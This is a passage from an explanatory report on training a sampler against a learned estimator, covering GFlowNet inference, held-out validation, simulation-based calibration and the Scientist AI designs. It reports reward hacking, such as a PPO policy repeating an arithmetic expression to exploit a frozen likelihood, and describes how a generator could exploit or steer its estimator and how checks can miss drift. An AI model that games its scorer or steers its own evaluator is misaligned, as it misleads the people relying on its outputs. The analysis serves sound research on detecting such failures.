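
Refreshing the frozen component can help even without new labels. *NOVER* (2025) scores a model's reasoning with a proxy based on perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. Updating the proxy to match the changing policy greatly reduced both overlong, garbled reasoning and responses with almost no reasoning, though the garbled reasoning still occurred occasionally.

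*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lets the reward model adapt to the policy's internal states during training. This makes it harder for the policy to exploit a fixed flaw, such as one reward model's tendency to score apologies highly. But it also lets the policy continuously influence its scorer, which freezing the reward model is meant to prevent.

### A language model as the frozen estimator

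*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain et al., 2023) trains samplers against a frozen likelihood. The hypothesis is a chain of reasoning Z that leads from a question X to an answer Y. A frozen language model supplies both the prior p(Z|X) and the likelihood p(Y|X, Z). The sampler starts as a copy of that model, and GFlowNet training moves it towards drawing each Z in proportion to the product of the prior and the likelihood.

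This approach was tested on continuing text, filling in missing sentences in stories, classifying film reviews and doing arithmetic. In the story task, GPT-4 rated the coherence of the completed stories at 3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.7 after ordinary supervised training. The available language models gave plausible stories low likelihoods, so one was first trained on the whole story collection and then frozen.

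In the arithmetic task, the sampler had to break a sum into steps for a calculator. It trained on problems with three or four numbers. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, used the same frozen model for its reward.

| Numbers in the problem | Supervised training | PPO | GFlowNet sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.1% | 30.6% | 95.2% |
| 4 | 19.6% | 13.7% | 75.4% |
| 5 (not in training) | 12.8% | 5.6% | 40.7% |

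PPO failed because it exploited errors in the frozen likelihood. For 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, it learned to repeat the expression without calculating anything. The frozen model gave this repetition a log-score of −2.39 and the correct steps −11.72, making the repetition over 10,000 times as probable.

The GFlowNet's success can't be due only to matching the whole distribution instead of seeking the highest reward, which is the explanation Hu, Jain and colleagues give. A sampler that matched these scores exactly would also repeat the expression over 10,000 times as often as it gave the correct steps. In their ablation, removing the 50 correct worked solutions initially in the sampler's store of training examples cut its accuracy on three-number problems from 95.2% to 22.6%. These solutions seem to have kept the sampler among good hypotheses that the frozen model underrated.

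In the film review experiment, the task was to decide whether a review was objective or subjective, using a short reason as the hidden hypothesis. The researchers kept the estimator, a language model, frozen while they trained the sampler. They then updated the estimator once on the sampler's reasons and the true labels.

| Labelled reviews | Supervised training | Sampler with frozen model | After updating the model |
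|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.3% | 71.4% | 75.2% |
| 20 | 69.1% | 81.1% | 78.7% |
| 50 | 89.7% | 87.7% | 89.9% |

The update helped in two cases and hurt in one, and each figure comes from three runs. One update is too few to show whether drift would build up, and classification accuracy does not measure whether the likelihoods are right. The sampler's reasons were also often poor explanations. For subjective reviews, the most common reason was that the review was "about a movie review".

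### What survives a thaw

A frozen estimator always gives the same likelihood for the same observation and hypothesis, provided its stored statistics are frozen along with its parameters. Its average error can still grow, because the sampler keeps training and changes which hypotheses it proposes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about reward models, which can predict accurately on the training distribution but still behave poorly on the distribution that an optimized policy produces.

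Freezing the estimator preserves its errors, and correcting them requires training it again. The hypotheses that the sampler proposes most often are then useful ones to check. In the Gaussian example with s = 2, suppose a developer learns the true likelihoods of the most frequently proposed tenth of hypotheses and corrects the estimator there. Once the sampler adjusts, the estimator's average overestimate on the sampler's draws falls from 4 nats to about 1.3. Correcting a random tenth would reduce it only to 3.9.

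*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) bases a training method for reward models on this idea, using the policy to find responses that expose the reward model's errors. The argument holds only if, among other conditions, training the policy exposes those errors and the KL penalty doesn't outweigh this effect.

Both cases rely on correct answers from outside the two networks. If the estimator instead learns from the sampler's own labels, the same hypotheses preserve or worsen the error. When the estimator already fits the observations and the sampler matches it exactly, refitting leaves the estimator unchanged, so the 4-nat overestimate remains. When the sampler produces only a few of the equally good hypotheses, refitting makes those few look even more likely.

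## What can held-out anchors detect?

Detecting and correcting drift in the estimator both require answers that neither network produced. A held-out anchor is a case with such an answer, which the developer keeps out of training and uses to measure error. The three kinds of anchor test different things.

| Anchor | What the developer compares | What this tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unused observations | The estimator's predictions with records it never trained on | Whether the estimator predicts observations well |
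| Cases with a known hypothesis | The networks' probabilities with what was actually true | Whether the likelihood or the posterior is right for cases like these |
| Small problems with an exact posterior | The sampler's output with Bayes' rule, summed over every hypothesis | Whether the sampler has learned its target |

A sampler that matches a wrong estimator will also match an exact posterior computed from that estimator's likelihoods, so this test misses the same error as the consistency check. Using the true likelihoods would expose the error, but they have to be known. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, point out that exact answers exist for only the simplest models, which usually differ in structure from the models people want to use.

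### Lamp readings and labelled evenings

Unused lamp readings, like the logbook, can't distinguish 0.9/0.3 from 0.6/0.6. The expected log loss (the negative of the average log-probability) is 0.673 nats per evening for both, compared with 0.778 for an estimator at 0.8/0.8. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026), which tests statistical programs written by language models, notes the same limit for causal structure. No check on predictions can distinguish two programs that make the same predictions but assume different causes.

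Suppose instead that somebody rings the neighbour's bell, so each record contains both h and x. The estimator's loss on a pair is −ln p(x|h). For the true estimator, the expected loss is

- at home: −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325
- away: −0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.7 ln 0.7 = 0.611
- average over both: 0.468.

The 0.6/0.6 estimator's predictions ignore h, so its average score is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673. The swapped estimator scores 1.119 when she is at home and 1.643 when she is away, for an average of 1.381. Over 100 pairs, the truth is expected to lead the 0.6/0.6 estimator by 100 × (0.673 − 0.468), or about 20.5 nats. The lead typically varies by about 5.6 nats from one set of 100 pairs to another. The last column below gives the number of pairs at which the expected lead is twice its typical variation.

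| Estimator | Expected loss per pair | Truth's expected lead over 100 pairs | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.3 (true) | 0.468 | – | – |
| 0.84 / 0.36 (slightly drifted) | 0.480 | 1.2 | 625 |
| 0.99 / 0.21 (overconfident) | 0.551 | 8.3 | 165 |
| 0.6 / 0.6 (h means nothing) | 0.673 | 20.5 | 30 |
| 0.3 / 0.9 (labels swapped) | 1.381 | 91.3 | 7 |

A few dozen evenings are enough to catch a collapsed estimator, but mild drift takes hundreds.

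In practice, the developer doesn't have the true estimator to compare with, and a loss of 0.673 doesn't look suspicious by itself because it is exactly the expected loss if the 0.6/0.6 estimator is right. The error is easier to see when the developer looks at each hypothesis separately. On 50 evenings when the neighbour is at home, this estimator predicts about 30 lit lamps, give or take 3.5, but the onlooker will see about 45.

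How the onlooker chooses the evenings also matters. If the onlooker rings only when the lamp is lit, the pairs no longer give a valid test of the likelihood, much as skipping dark evenings distorts the logbook. The pairs can still test the sampler, because the resident should be at home on 75% of those evenings.

A single known case gives very little evidence about whether a sampler is correct. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) notes that a correct 95% interval misses the truth 5% of the time. Similarly, on the 15% of evenings when the neighbour is away and the timer has lit the lamp, the correct sampler gives the right answer, "away", a probability of only 0.25, while a coin toss gives it 0.5.

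### Simulation-based calibration

If the developer can simulate observations, known hypotheses cost nothing but computing time. Simulation-based calibration, which Talts and colleagues introduced, uses them to test a sampler without knowing any exact posterior:

1. Draw a hypothesis from the prior and treat it as the truth.
2. Simulate an observation from that hypothesis.
3. Give the sampler the observation and take, say, 99 draws.
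4. Reduce each hypothesis to a single number, and count how many of the 99 draws fall below the truth. This count is the truth's rank.
5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

Given the observation, the true hypothesis is a random draw from the posterior. If the sampler is correct, the true hypothesis and the 99 draws come from the same distribution, so the true hypothesis is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions and the histogram is flat.

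The shape of an uneven histogram helps identify the error. If the sampler's distributions are too wide, the truth ranks near the middle of the draws too often and the histogram has a hump. If they are too narrow, the truth ranks near the top or bottom too often and the histogram is high at both ends. If the draws are too low on average, the ranks shift upward. When a hypothesis can take only a few values, many draws will equal the truth. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) handles these ties by choosing the rank at random among the tied positions.

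Suppose we simulate lamps from the true likelihoods and test the overconfident sampler, which gives "at home" a probability of 0.825 when the lamp is on and 0.0125 when it is off. With many draws per evening, the lowest 17.5% of ranks come up about 1.2 times as often as they should, and the highest 1.25% about 4.5 times as often. The sampler's average probability for "at home" is 0.5, which matches the prior, so a check on the average alone would not detect the error.

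In joint training, the obvious simulator for simulation-based calibration is the estimator itself. Any sampler that matches its estimator then passes, so the test cannot detect drift. Talts and colleagues say that the method validates only the computation, not whether the model can capture the truth.

### The sampler that ignores the data

A wrong sampler can pass the standard test even when the simulator is perfect. Suppose the sampler ignores the lamp and always draws from the prior. The true hypothesis also came from the prior, so the truth and the draws have the same distribution and the ranks are uniform. This matters because posterior collapse produces a sampler that returns the prior. *GenSBI* (2026), a software library for simulation-based inference, describes passing the test as a necessary condition for a correct posterior.

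Modrák and colleagues explain that the errors cancel because the histogram combines observations whose ranks are too high with others whose ranks are too low. Their remedy is to rank the hypotheses by a number that also depends on the observation, and they recommend the likelihood. In the lamp example, the true hypothesis has the higher likelihood when she is at home with the lamp on (45% of evenings) or away with it off (35%). A coin-tossing sampler picks the hypothesis with the higher likelihood only half the time, so the truth lands in the upper half of the ranks on 80% of evenings instead of 50%.

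In a test on a model with two unknown means and three data points, ranks based on the parameters alone looked fine when the sampler returned the prior, but ranks based on the likelihood showed large discrepancies after a handful of simulations. When the sampler ignored only one of the three data points, it took about 20 simulations to detect the error. When it ignored one of 20 data points, the likelihood of the whole dataset showed only a small discrepancy even after 1,000 simulations, though the likelihood of the ignored point alone showed the problem fairly quickly.

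They also prove that for any wrong posterior, some test quantity will detect the error. Their example is the ratio of the correct posterior to the sampler's, but a developer would need to know the correct posterior to compute it. The likelihood is a practical substitute, but the test then depends on having a good likelihood. At 0.6/0.6, both hypotheses have the same likelihood, so every comparison is a tie and the coin-tossing sampler passes.

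*Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) ranks by distance instead. For each simulated case, the test picks a random reference point and computes the share of the sampler's draws that lie closer to it than the true value does. Across many cases, this share should be uniformly distributed. The test needs only samples, and it detected a biased sampler in a problem with 256 unknowns, the pixels of a galaxy's image before gravity distorted it.

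The paper proves that passing for every possible placement of the reference points, including placements that depend on the observation, guarantees a correct posterior. A real test tries only some placements. In the paper's experiment, a sampler that returned the prior passed when the reference points ignored the observations, but failed when each point was placed near the first observed value. The paper leaves users to decide whether this kind of failure is a risk, but for a jointly trained pair it clearly is.

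The test can also miss errors because it averages over everything the prior allows. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) focus the test on the real observation. They run the sampler on that observation, draw a hypothesis from its output, and simulate a second observation from the hypothesis. They then run the sampler again on both observations. The hypothesis should have a uniform rank among the new draws. In a model with 50 groups of five measurements, the new test found a small region where inference failed, which the standard test missed even with many repetitions. The sampler must be able to handle two observations at once, and the second still comes from the model.

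### When the simulator is wrong

All these tests assume that the simulator accurately describes how the world behaves. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) calls a simulator misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the real distribution of observations. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) acknowledges that, by this definition, realistic simulators are always misspecified to some degree.

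Amortized samplers have an additional problem here. A converged Markov chain samples from the posterior of the assumed model, even if that model is wrong. According to *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a trained network can deviate from even that posterior when real data differ from its simulated training data. Its output then depends partly on the network's quirks. A sampler can therefore pass every calibration test on simulated lamps and still fail on real ones.

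The posterior predictive check does use real data. The developer takes a real observation, draws hypotheses from the sampler, simulates new observations from them and checks whether the real one looks typical. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) describes this as one of the few diagnostics that react to a wrong simulator. A failure could come from the sampler or the simulator, and a pass doesn't validate either.

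The check can only detect errors that affect the features it compares. In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, it detected a missing group structure in 80% of cases but one kind of faulty formula in only 26%, because the faulty programs still reproduced the averages and spreads it examined. A model that predicts too wide a range can also pass, since almost any observation looks typical of it. Säilynoja and colleagues add that the check uses the same data to fit and to test, which makes it easier to pass.

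An evening with a bell-ringer is more useful than a simulated one, but much harder to get, which is why the number of cases matters.

### How many anchors are enough

Suppose each anchor gives a score of 0 or 1, such as whether the sampler's favourite hypothesis was wrong. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average over n independent anchors can be from the true average. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use it in this form:

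probability of missing by τ or more ≤ 2 exp(−2τ²n).

Estimating the error rate to within 0.01 with 99% confidence means setting both the right-hand side and τ to 0.01, which gives n = ln(200)/(2 × 0.0001), or about 26,500 anchors. Halving the margin takes four times as many. The anchors must come from the same population as the cases the system will face, and the developer must choose the score before looking at them.

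The log loss has no upper bound, and it is infinite if the estimator gives zero probability to something that happens. If the developer keeps the estimator's probabilities from going below 0.001, the loss ranges from 0 to 6.9. The number of anchors required grows with the square of the range, so the same guarantee to within 0.01 nats takes about 1.3 million anchors. This is a worst-case figure, and many estimators would need far fewer.

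When a test finds no failures, the rule of three gives a better bound. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n cases without a failure, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. At that confidence, 300 anchors without a failure rule out failure rates above 1%, and ruling out rates above one in a million takes three million cases.

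Held-out anchors can't easily rule out rare, severe errors. If an error occurs once in 10,000 cases, a test with 1,000 anchors has a 90% chance of missing it. Finding it once would raise the measured error rate by only 0.001, even if that one error does more harm than all the others combined.

In the lamp example, the estimators' scores can depend heavily on a few cases. The overconfident estimator's worst mistake is to give a dark lamp a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1 when the neighbour is at home. The neighbour is at home with the lamp dark on only 5% of evenings, so there is a 21% chance that 30 labelled evenings include no such case. The overconfident estimator will then usually outscore the true one.

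Joint training makes this worse, because the sampler proposes hypotheses more often when the estimator scores them too high. The frozen estimator with Gaussian errors of 2 nats overestimates the log-likelihood by 8 nats or more for about one hypothesis in 32,000, so a random check of 1,000 hypotheses would almost certainly miss them all. A sampler that matches its target proposes such hypotheses about once in 44 draws, so checking its proposals would find them much sooner. Labelled evenings can't replace those checks, because each one contains the true hypothesis, and the sampler's mistakes involve false ones.

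### How anchors wear out

These bounds assume that nothing about the system depends on the anchors. A developer who uses anchor scores to choose which version to keep breaks this assumption, even if no gradient comes from the anchors.

Suppose a training run saves 20 checkpoints, all with a true error rate of 20%, and the developer scores each on 100 anchors. Each score is typically off by 4 percentage points. If these deviations are independent, the best checkpoint will appear to have an error rate of about 12.5%, or about 17.6% with 1,000 anchors. Choosing that checkpoint does no harm here, since all 20 are equally good, but its score understates its true error rate.

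For a fixed list of candidates, a somewhat larger test set solves the problem. Bounding the error of all 20 at once, to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, takes about 41,500 anchors instead of 26,500. Choices that depend on earlier scores, such as changing the sampler's learning rate after a poor result and testing again, are much harder to account for. Stopping rules create the same difficulty. He and colleagues used held-out observations to decide when to end the sampler's extra updates, which made those observations part of the training procedure.

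Dwork and colleagues showed the danger using pure noise. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. They kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. No classifier could beat 50% accuracy on new cases, but this one scored over 63% on the held-out set.

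### The reusable holdout

Their solution puts an algorithm called Thresholdout between the developer and the held-out set. The developer submits a score to check, and the algorithm computes its average on both the training set and the held-out set. If the two averages are close, it returns the training average, so the developer learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out average plus random noise and deducts one from a budget. The algorithm stops answering when the budget runs out. Random noise in the threshold also keeps the developer from working out individual held-out cases.

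In the noise experiment, Thresholdout kept the classifier from overfitting to the held-out set, and the accuracy it reported was within about 4 percentage points of the true accuracy. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of questions that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size.

However, the constants in the proof are very large. Suppose a developer wants to ask 100 questions, up to ten of which may reveal overfitting, with every answer accurate to 0.05 at 99% confidence. The theorem requires about 65 million held-out cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, a fresh set of 2,000 cases for each question, or 200,000 in total, would give the same guarantee. Dwork and colleagues say that the theoretical settings are not meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in their experiment,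 so the proven guarantee doesn't cover the good result they got there.

A second algorithm, SparseValidate, gives only pass or fail answers and is more practical for small budgets. If a developer asks 20 questions and stops after two failures, at most 211 sequences of answers are possible. The chance of a misleading held-out average on any one question is then at most 211 times what it would be with a fresh set. Doubling the set from 26,500 to about 53,000 anchors makes up for this. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also restricts answers to a single bit.

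Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than quadratically many adaptive questions, relative to the sample size, from an adversary who knows the true distribution. This limit applies to reusable holdouts, which also only keep anchors reliable under repeated use. If the anchors were collected only in summer, scores on them will still be wrong for winter.

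### Measuring with anchors or training on them

The developer could instead add the labelled evenings to the training data, which would constrain the estimator in a way that lamp readings cannot. Suppose labelled evenings make up 1% of a long logbook, and the sampler computes the exact posterior for the rest before each refit. An estimator that starts at 0.6/0.6 then moves 1% of the remaining distance to 0.9/0.3 with each refit. It reaches 0.79/0.41 after 100 refits and is very close to the true values after 500. Even the swapped estimator recovers, because only the labelled evenings favour one point on the line over the others.

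This works only if the sampler improves along with the estimator. If the sampler keeps tossing coins, the other 99% of evenings hold the estimator at 0.603/0.597, no matter how often it is refitted. As with mixing real and generated observations, a small share of good data helps most when the rest of the system can improve in response.

Once the estimator has trained on the anchors, its score on them is no longer independent evidence. The lamp's estimator has only two numbers to adjust, so the distortion in its score would be small. A large network can memorize every labelled case and score perfectly without improving on other cases.

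A developer can split the anchors between training and testing, but then has fewer for each. With 100 labelled evenings, a developer might train on 70 and test on 30. Training on the 70 together with a long logbook would typically leave each likelihood off by about 0.04. The other 30 could show that the estimator hadn't collapsed to 0.6/0.6, but they would be far too few to detect an error as small as 0.04.

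## How does the Scientist AI proposal separate its world model from its inference machine?

Scientist AI uses real observations to determine which theories about the world it accepts, through a component called the world model. It uses computing power to train a second component, the inference machine, which applies those theories to answer users' questions. The inference machine can learn entirely from examples that the world model generates.

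Bengio and Hu gave an early version of the argument in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*. A large language model uses one network both to store knowledge and to reason with it. They argued that knowledge should be compact, because a large network easily overfits limited data, but that reasoning needs a large network, because even a few simple rules can have very complicated consequences. They wanted to separate knowledge from reasoning but "learn them simultaneously", so the two could still co-adapt.

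### From observations to answers

In the 2025 design, a theory is a set of statements about causes and effects, written in natural or formal language. The inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and outputs the probability of Y given X. The correct output is an average of all the theories' predictions, weighted by each theory's posterior probability. Bengio and colleagues describe the training flow without equations:

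1. The developer collects observations and chooses a prior that favours short theories.
2. The world model, a neural network, proposes theories. Training moves its probability for each one towards prior times likelihood.
3. The world model generates synthetic examples from the theories it proposes. Each example lists some variables, their values and their direct causes.
4. The inference machine trains on these examples, with a loss that measures how far its answers are from the probabilities the theories imply.
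5. A user asks a question, and the inference machine answers in one quick step. For hard questions, it can first generate explanations and use them to refine the answer.

Suppose the world model has converged on the true theory of the lamp, 0.9/0.3, and generates 1,000 evenings from it. The neighbour is at home with the lamp on in 450 of them and away with the lamp on in 150. A network trained on these evenings learns that when the lamp is on, the neighbour is at home with probability 450/600, or 0.75. As in simulation-based science, the records include h, so the inference machine trains on complete pairs.

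The network would learn a wrong theory just as reliably. If the world model had settled on 0.6/0.6, the synthetic records would contain 300 lit evenings of each kind, and the network would learn 0.5. Developers can also add real data at this stage, but the design does not require it.

### Which component is the sampler?

The roles depend on whether the hypothesis is a whole theory or a single hidden fact.

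| Hypothesis | Observation | Sampler | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A causal theory | The whole dataset | World model | The theory's own equations, or the inference machine when they are too hard to evaluate |
| A hidden fact, such as "she is at home" | One record, such as a lit lamp | Inference machine | The theories from the world model |

The world model and inference machine only partly correspond to the sampler and likelihood estimator. For whole theories, the world model is the sampler, and the inference machine is the estimator whenever it has to approximate a likelihood. A simple theory already specifies the likelihood, so it needs no second network. For single facts, the inference machine turns observations into probabilities for hypotheses, which is usually the sampler's role.

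The inference machine can be trained on synthetic data, despite the rule that an estimator should learn only from observed data, because step 4 trains it to match the theories, and more generated examples can help it do so. This doesn't cause model collapse as long as information flows only from the world model to the inference machine. Mistakes in the inference machine then make the answers worse but don't change the theories.

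### Why separate them?

The main argument is that describing how the world works takes far fewer bits than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, yet playing well takes a large neural network. The laws of physics are short too, but using them to predict the properties of a molecule can require an enormous simulation.

If so, the system needs only enough real data to identify the right theory. Suppose the theory is 1,000 bits long, so there are 2^1000 candidates. A yes-or-no observation provides at most one bit, so identifying the theory takes at least 1,000 observations, and more if they are noisy or overlap. A network that learned the answers directly might have billions of parameters to fit. Bengio and colleagues argue that synthetic examples can provide the extra training data such a network needs, since their number depends only on the available computing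 power.

Synthetic data can also cover rare situations. A logbook of 300 evenings contains about three holidays, but a theory that includes holidays can generate 10,000 of them. Training on these examples helps the inference machine learn what the theory implies about holidays, but it adds no evidence about real holidays beyond the original three.

Go supports only half the argument, because its rules are known in advance. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that model-based methods have done less well when the system has to learn the world model, which they attribute partly to overconfidence. A model trained by maximum likelihood can settle on one theory when several fit equally well, and a search for good actions then finds "false treasures" that exist only in the model.

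Suppose five theories fit the data equally well. An action gains 20 units under one of them and loses 10 under each of the others. The expected result is a gain of 20 if a planner uses only the first theory, but a loss of 4 if it averages over all five. Averaging removes the illusory gain, but it would not remove an error that all five theories share.

Averaging also changes how the system handles a logbook that many theories fit. The theories 0.9/0.3 and 0.3/0.9 are equally long and fit the lamp readings equally well, so they get the same posterior weight. After a dark lamp, one gives "at home" a probability of 0.125 and the other 0.875, so their average is 0.5. The 0.6/0.6 theory also gives 0.5, so its weight doesn't change the answer. That answer is right given only the logbook. A system that averages correctly would report this uncertainty, whereas a single estimator's answer depends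 on where training happened to leave it on the line a + b = 1.2.

### The inference machine helps choose the theories

The separation is incomplete, because step 2 needs the likelihood of the data under each theory. At scale, both theories and data describe only part of the world, so computing a likelihood means summing over everything they leave out. This sum is usually too large to compute. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that the inference machine may estimate the likelihoods, and its errors then affect which theories survive.

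According to the Scientist AI proposal, these errors will probably count against detailed theories. Such a theory often gives high probability to only a few configurations of the variables, and an inference machine with limited computing power may not find them. If it misses them, it underestimates the theory's likelihood, and the theory loses posterior weight.

Bengio and colleagues present the pressure on computing resources as useful. Quantum physics could in principle predict how a large molecule behaves, but the calculation requires too much computation, so the system would favour approximate chemical theories for large molecules and biology for larger living systems. They also argue that this pressure makes theories with hidden agendas less likely, since working out a secret plan would leave less capacity for accurate predictions.

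Preferring a theory that needs little compute is reasonable when it predicts better within the available compute. But a theory can look bad simply because the inference machine has had little training on it.

Suppose theory A is true, and theory B is a simpler rival with the same prior. The average log-likelihood per record is −0.50 for A and −0.52 for B, so A leads by 20 nats over 1,000 records. If the inference machine underestimates A's likelihood by 3% on every record, A loses about 30 nats in total. B then leads by about 10 nats, which makes it about 22,000 times as probable as A. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel out, shifting the total by only about 1 nat, but Bengio and colleagues expect errors to be in the same direction for theories that are hard to compute.

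The synthetic data can then make the error last. The world model draws its examples from the theories to which it gives high weight, so only about 45 in a million come from A. The inference machine therefore trains almost entirely on B, and its likelihoods for A do not improve. If the network has little spare capacity, training on B may even make them worse, which is drift in the strict sense. A consistency check would still pass, because the world model's weights match the inference machine's likelihoods and the inference machine's answers match the world model's examples.

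No false observation has entered the dataset. The loop also depends on where training starts. If half of the early examples had come from A, the inference machine might have learned to compute A's likelihood well enough for A to win.

A freezing phase could show whether A lost only because the inference machine underestimated its likelihood. The developer would hold the world model fixed, train the inference machine on many examples from A, and recompute both likelihoods. In this example, A would lead again if its estimated log-likelihood rose by more than 0.01 per record. Bengio and colleagues note that GFlowNet training can choose examples where the current approximation is poor, which could serve the same purpose during ordinary training. The developer would have to direct this training at theories to which the posterior already assigns very low probability.

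### Experiments that the system proposes

Bengio and colleagues describe a second loop, a research cycle in which a dedicated network proposes experiments, people carry them out or simulate them, and the results are added to the dataset. The network favours experiments with a high information gain, meaning those whose results should most reduce the uncertainty about which theory is right.

To estimate the gain, the system draws a candidate experiment, then a theory, then an outcome that the theory predicts. It records a log probability ratio that measures how strongly the outcome would support the theory. A second network learns to predict this value for new experiments, so training the proposer does not require simulating every possible outcome.

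For the lamp, suppose the system gives equal weight to two theories: 0.9/0.3, where the lamp is lit with probability 0.9 when she is at home and 0.3 when she is away, and 0.6/0.6, where the probability is 0.6 either way. Reading the lamp again has an information gain of zero, because the overall probability of a lit lamp is 0.6 under both theories. Ringing the bell as well has an expected gain of 0.063 nats on evenings when she is at home and 0.046 when she is away, an average of about 0.055. The system would therefore select labelled evenings, and because those records can settle which theory is right, the loop protects against drift in this case.

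The protection weakens once a theory has little weight left. If the 0.9/0.3 theory has a probability of only 0.001, the expected gain from a labelled evening falls to about 0.0002 nats, less than 1/200 of its previous value. The network would then propose other experiments, and the mistaken weight could go uncorrected for lack of evidence. So the likelihood loop can affect which data are collected, even if every result is recorded accurately.

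This also complicates the same paper's claim that the system learns from a "static dataset" with no feedback loop to the outside world. The dataset can be static during one training run and still reflect the system's earlier proposals. Later work addresses this in two ways. Fornasiere and colleagues say that their system runs no experiments and has no drive to resolve uncertainty, so it averages over theories that fit equally well. In the June 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues allow later observations to be added only to the dataset for a future training run. People could still use the system's answers to decide what to measure next.

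### What convergence guarantees

Bengio and colleagues claim that the 2025 Scientist AI system gets closer to the correct probabilities with more computing power. They reason that the GFlowNet loss is zero only when the network matches its target, so a larger network and longer training should bring the output closer to that target, and the supply of synthetic training examples is unlimited.

Zero loss guarantees only that the world model matches its target, which is the prior times the likelihood. If the inference machine supplies a wrong likelihood, a world model with zero loss matches the wrong posterior exactly. The two losses together have a unique solution if the inference machine is also exact for every theory, including those the world model considers improbable. But a network trained on only 45 examples of theory A per million can have a very low average loss and still be wrong about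 A.

The phrase "limited only by computation" applies to how well the inference machine can learn a given set of theories, but choosing between those theories still takes real evidence.

The 2025 paper discusses one exception to uniqueness at length. A conditional probability is a ratio, and when the condition is impossible, both parts of the ratio are zero, so any answer satisfies the training objective. Bengio and colleagues propose that the system reject contradictory questions, as well as questions with extremely improbable premises if a wrong answer could do harm.

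The Scientist AI proposal acknowledges that with finite computing power, the world model can miss a mode, which is a whole region of good theories, or find the right region but get the details slightly wrong. It compares the search to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, because nobody can be sure that there isn't a higher peak somewhere else.

The Scientist AI proposal suggests giving the system all existing human theories as candidates to reduce the first risk, and using confidence intervals to address the second, with a more cautious safety threshold when the interval is wide. These intervals are less useful against a missed mode. Suppose two theories are equally well supported, and an action has a 40% chance of causing harm under the first and none under the second. The correct estimate is 20%. A system that never found the first theory would estimate zero, and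 its interval could be very narrow if it had computed the second theory's predictions accurately.

Evidence is lacking on how often this happens at scale. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers have tried these methods only on theories in specific domains, short enough that networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems can generate them.

### A free generator and a neutral estimator

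In March 2026, LawZero, the Montréal nonprofit developing Scientist AI, published a redesign by Fornasiere and colleagues. The 2025 version separated learning about the world from answering questions, and both components were meant to handle uncertainty in a properly Bayesian way. The redesign instead separates proposing ideas from judging them. A generator suggests hypotheses, arguments and causal mechanisms, while an estimator assigns probabilities. Much of the world model is now implicit in the estimator, and the generator makes parts of it explicit so that people can inspect them.

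Only the estimator has to be neutral, because the generator's proposals have no effect unless they pass the estimator's check. This makes the safety problem smaller, because developers can concentrate on one component, but the whole design then depends on that component's accuracy.

Fornasiere and colleagues' comparison with an untrusted prover and a trusted verifier works well in mathematics. Suppose someone claims that 2,021 is not prime and offers the factors 43 and 47. Finding factors can be hard, but anyone can check them with one multiplication, and the check works even if the person offering them is dishonest. No proposed pair will pass if the number is prime, and checking many pairs doesn't change the rules of multiplication.

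A learned estimator has neither of these strengths by default. A generator can find and exploit the estimator's errors, and if the two networks train together, the generator's proposals can also change how the estimator scores later proposals. The comparison therefore describes what the estimator would have to achieve, but is not evidence that a neural network can achieve it.

### How the Explainer can influence the Predictor

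The June 2026 version defines the two roles more precisely. Bengio and colleagues call the estimator the Predictor and the generator the Explainer. When the Predictor estimates the probability of a statement, the Explainer can generate other statements that might be relevant. The Predictor estimates how likely these are to be true, estimates the probability of the original statement under each possibility, and averages the results. It can also estimate the probability without the Explainer.

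The Explainer chooses which hidden statements to consider, but the Predictor supplies their truth values. The Explainer has less power than the sampler in GFlowNet-EM, because that sampler fills in the hidden values itself.

If the Predictor's probabilities were perfectly coherent, the Explainer's choice of z would not affect the exact average, because P(y) = P(z)P(y | z) + P(not z)P(y | not z) for any z. In practice, the choice matters wherever the Predictor's probabilities are inconsistent.

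Suppose the Predictor directly estimates a 0.1 probability that a drug will harm patients. The Explainer could then generate the statement that the drug builds up in the liver. If the Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.5, and puts the risk of harm at 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, the average risk is 0.4, four times the direct estimate. If the Explainer had instead generated the statement that the pill is blue, the risk would have been 0.1 either way, so the average would have matched the direct estimate and the contradiction would have stayed hidden.

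Training is supposed to penalize such contradictions, but it also uses the Explainer's suggestions. The Predictor receives gradients through the probabilities it gives to the suggested statements, so an Explainer that keeps suggesting irrelevant statements would leave the Predictor's errors uncorrected.

The Explainer's reward could encourage this. The 2025 paper proposed training a network to find short explanations that reduce the uncertainty of an answer. The direct answer's uncertainty, measured by entropy, is 0.33 nats. The liver statement raises it to 0.59 on average, while the statement about colour leaves it unchanged. An Explainer trained with that reward would learn to avoid the statement that exposes the error.

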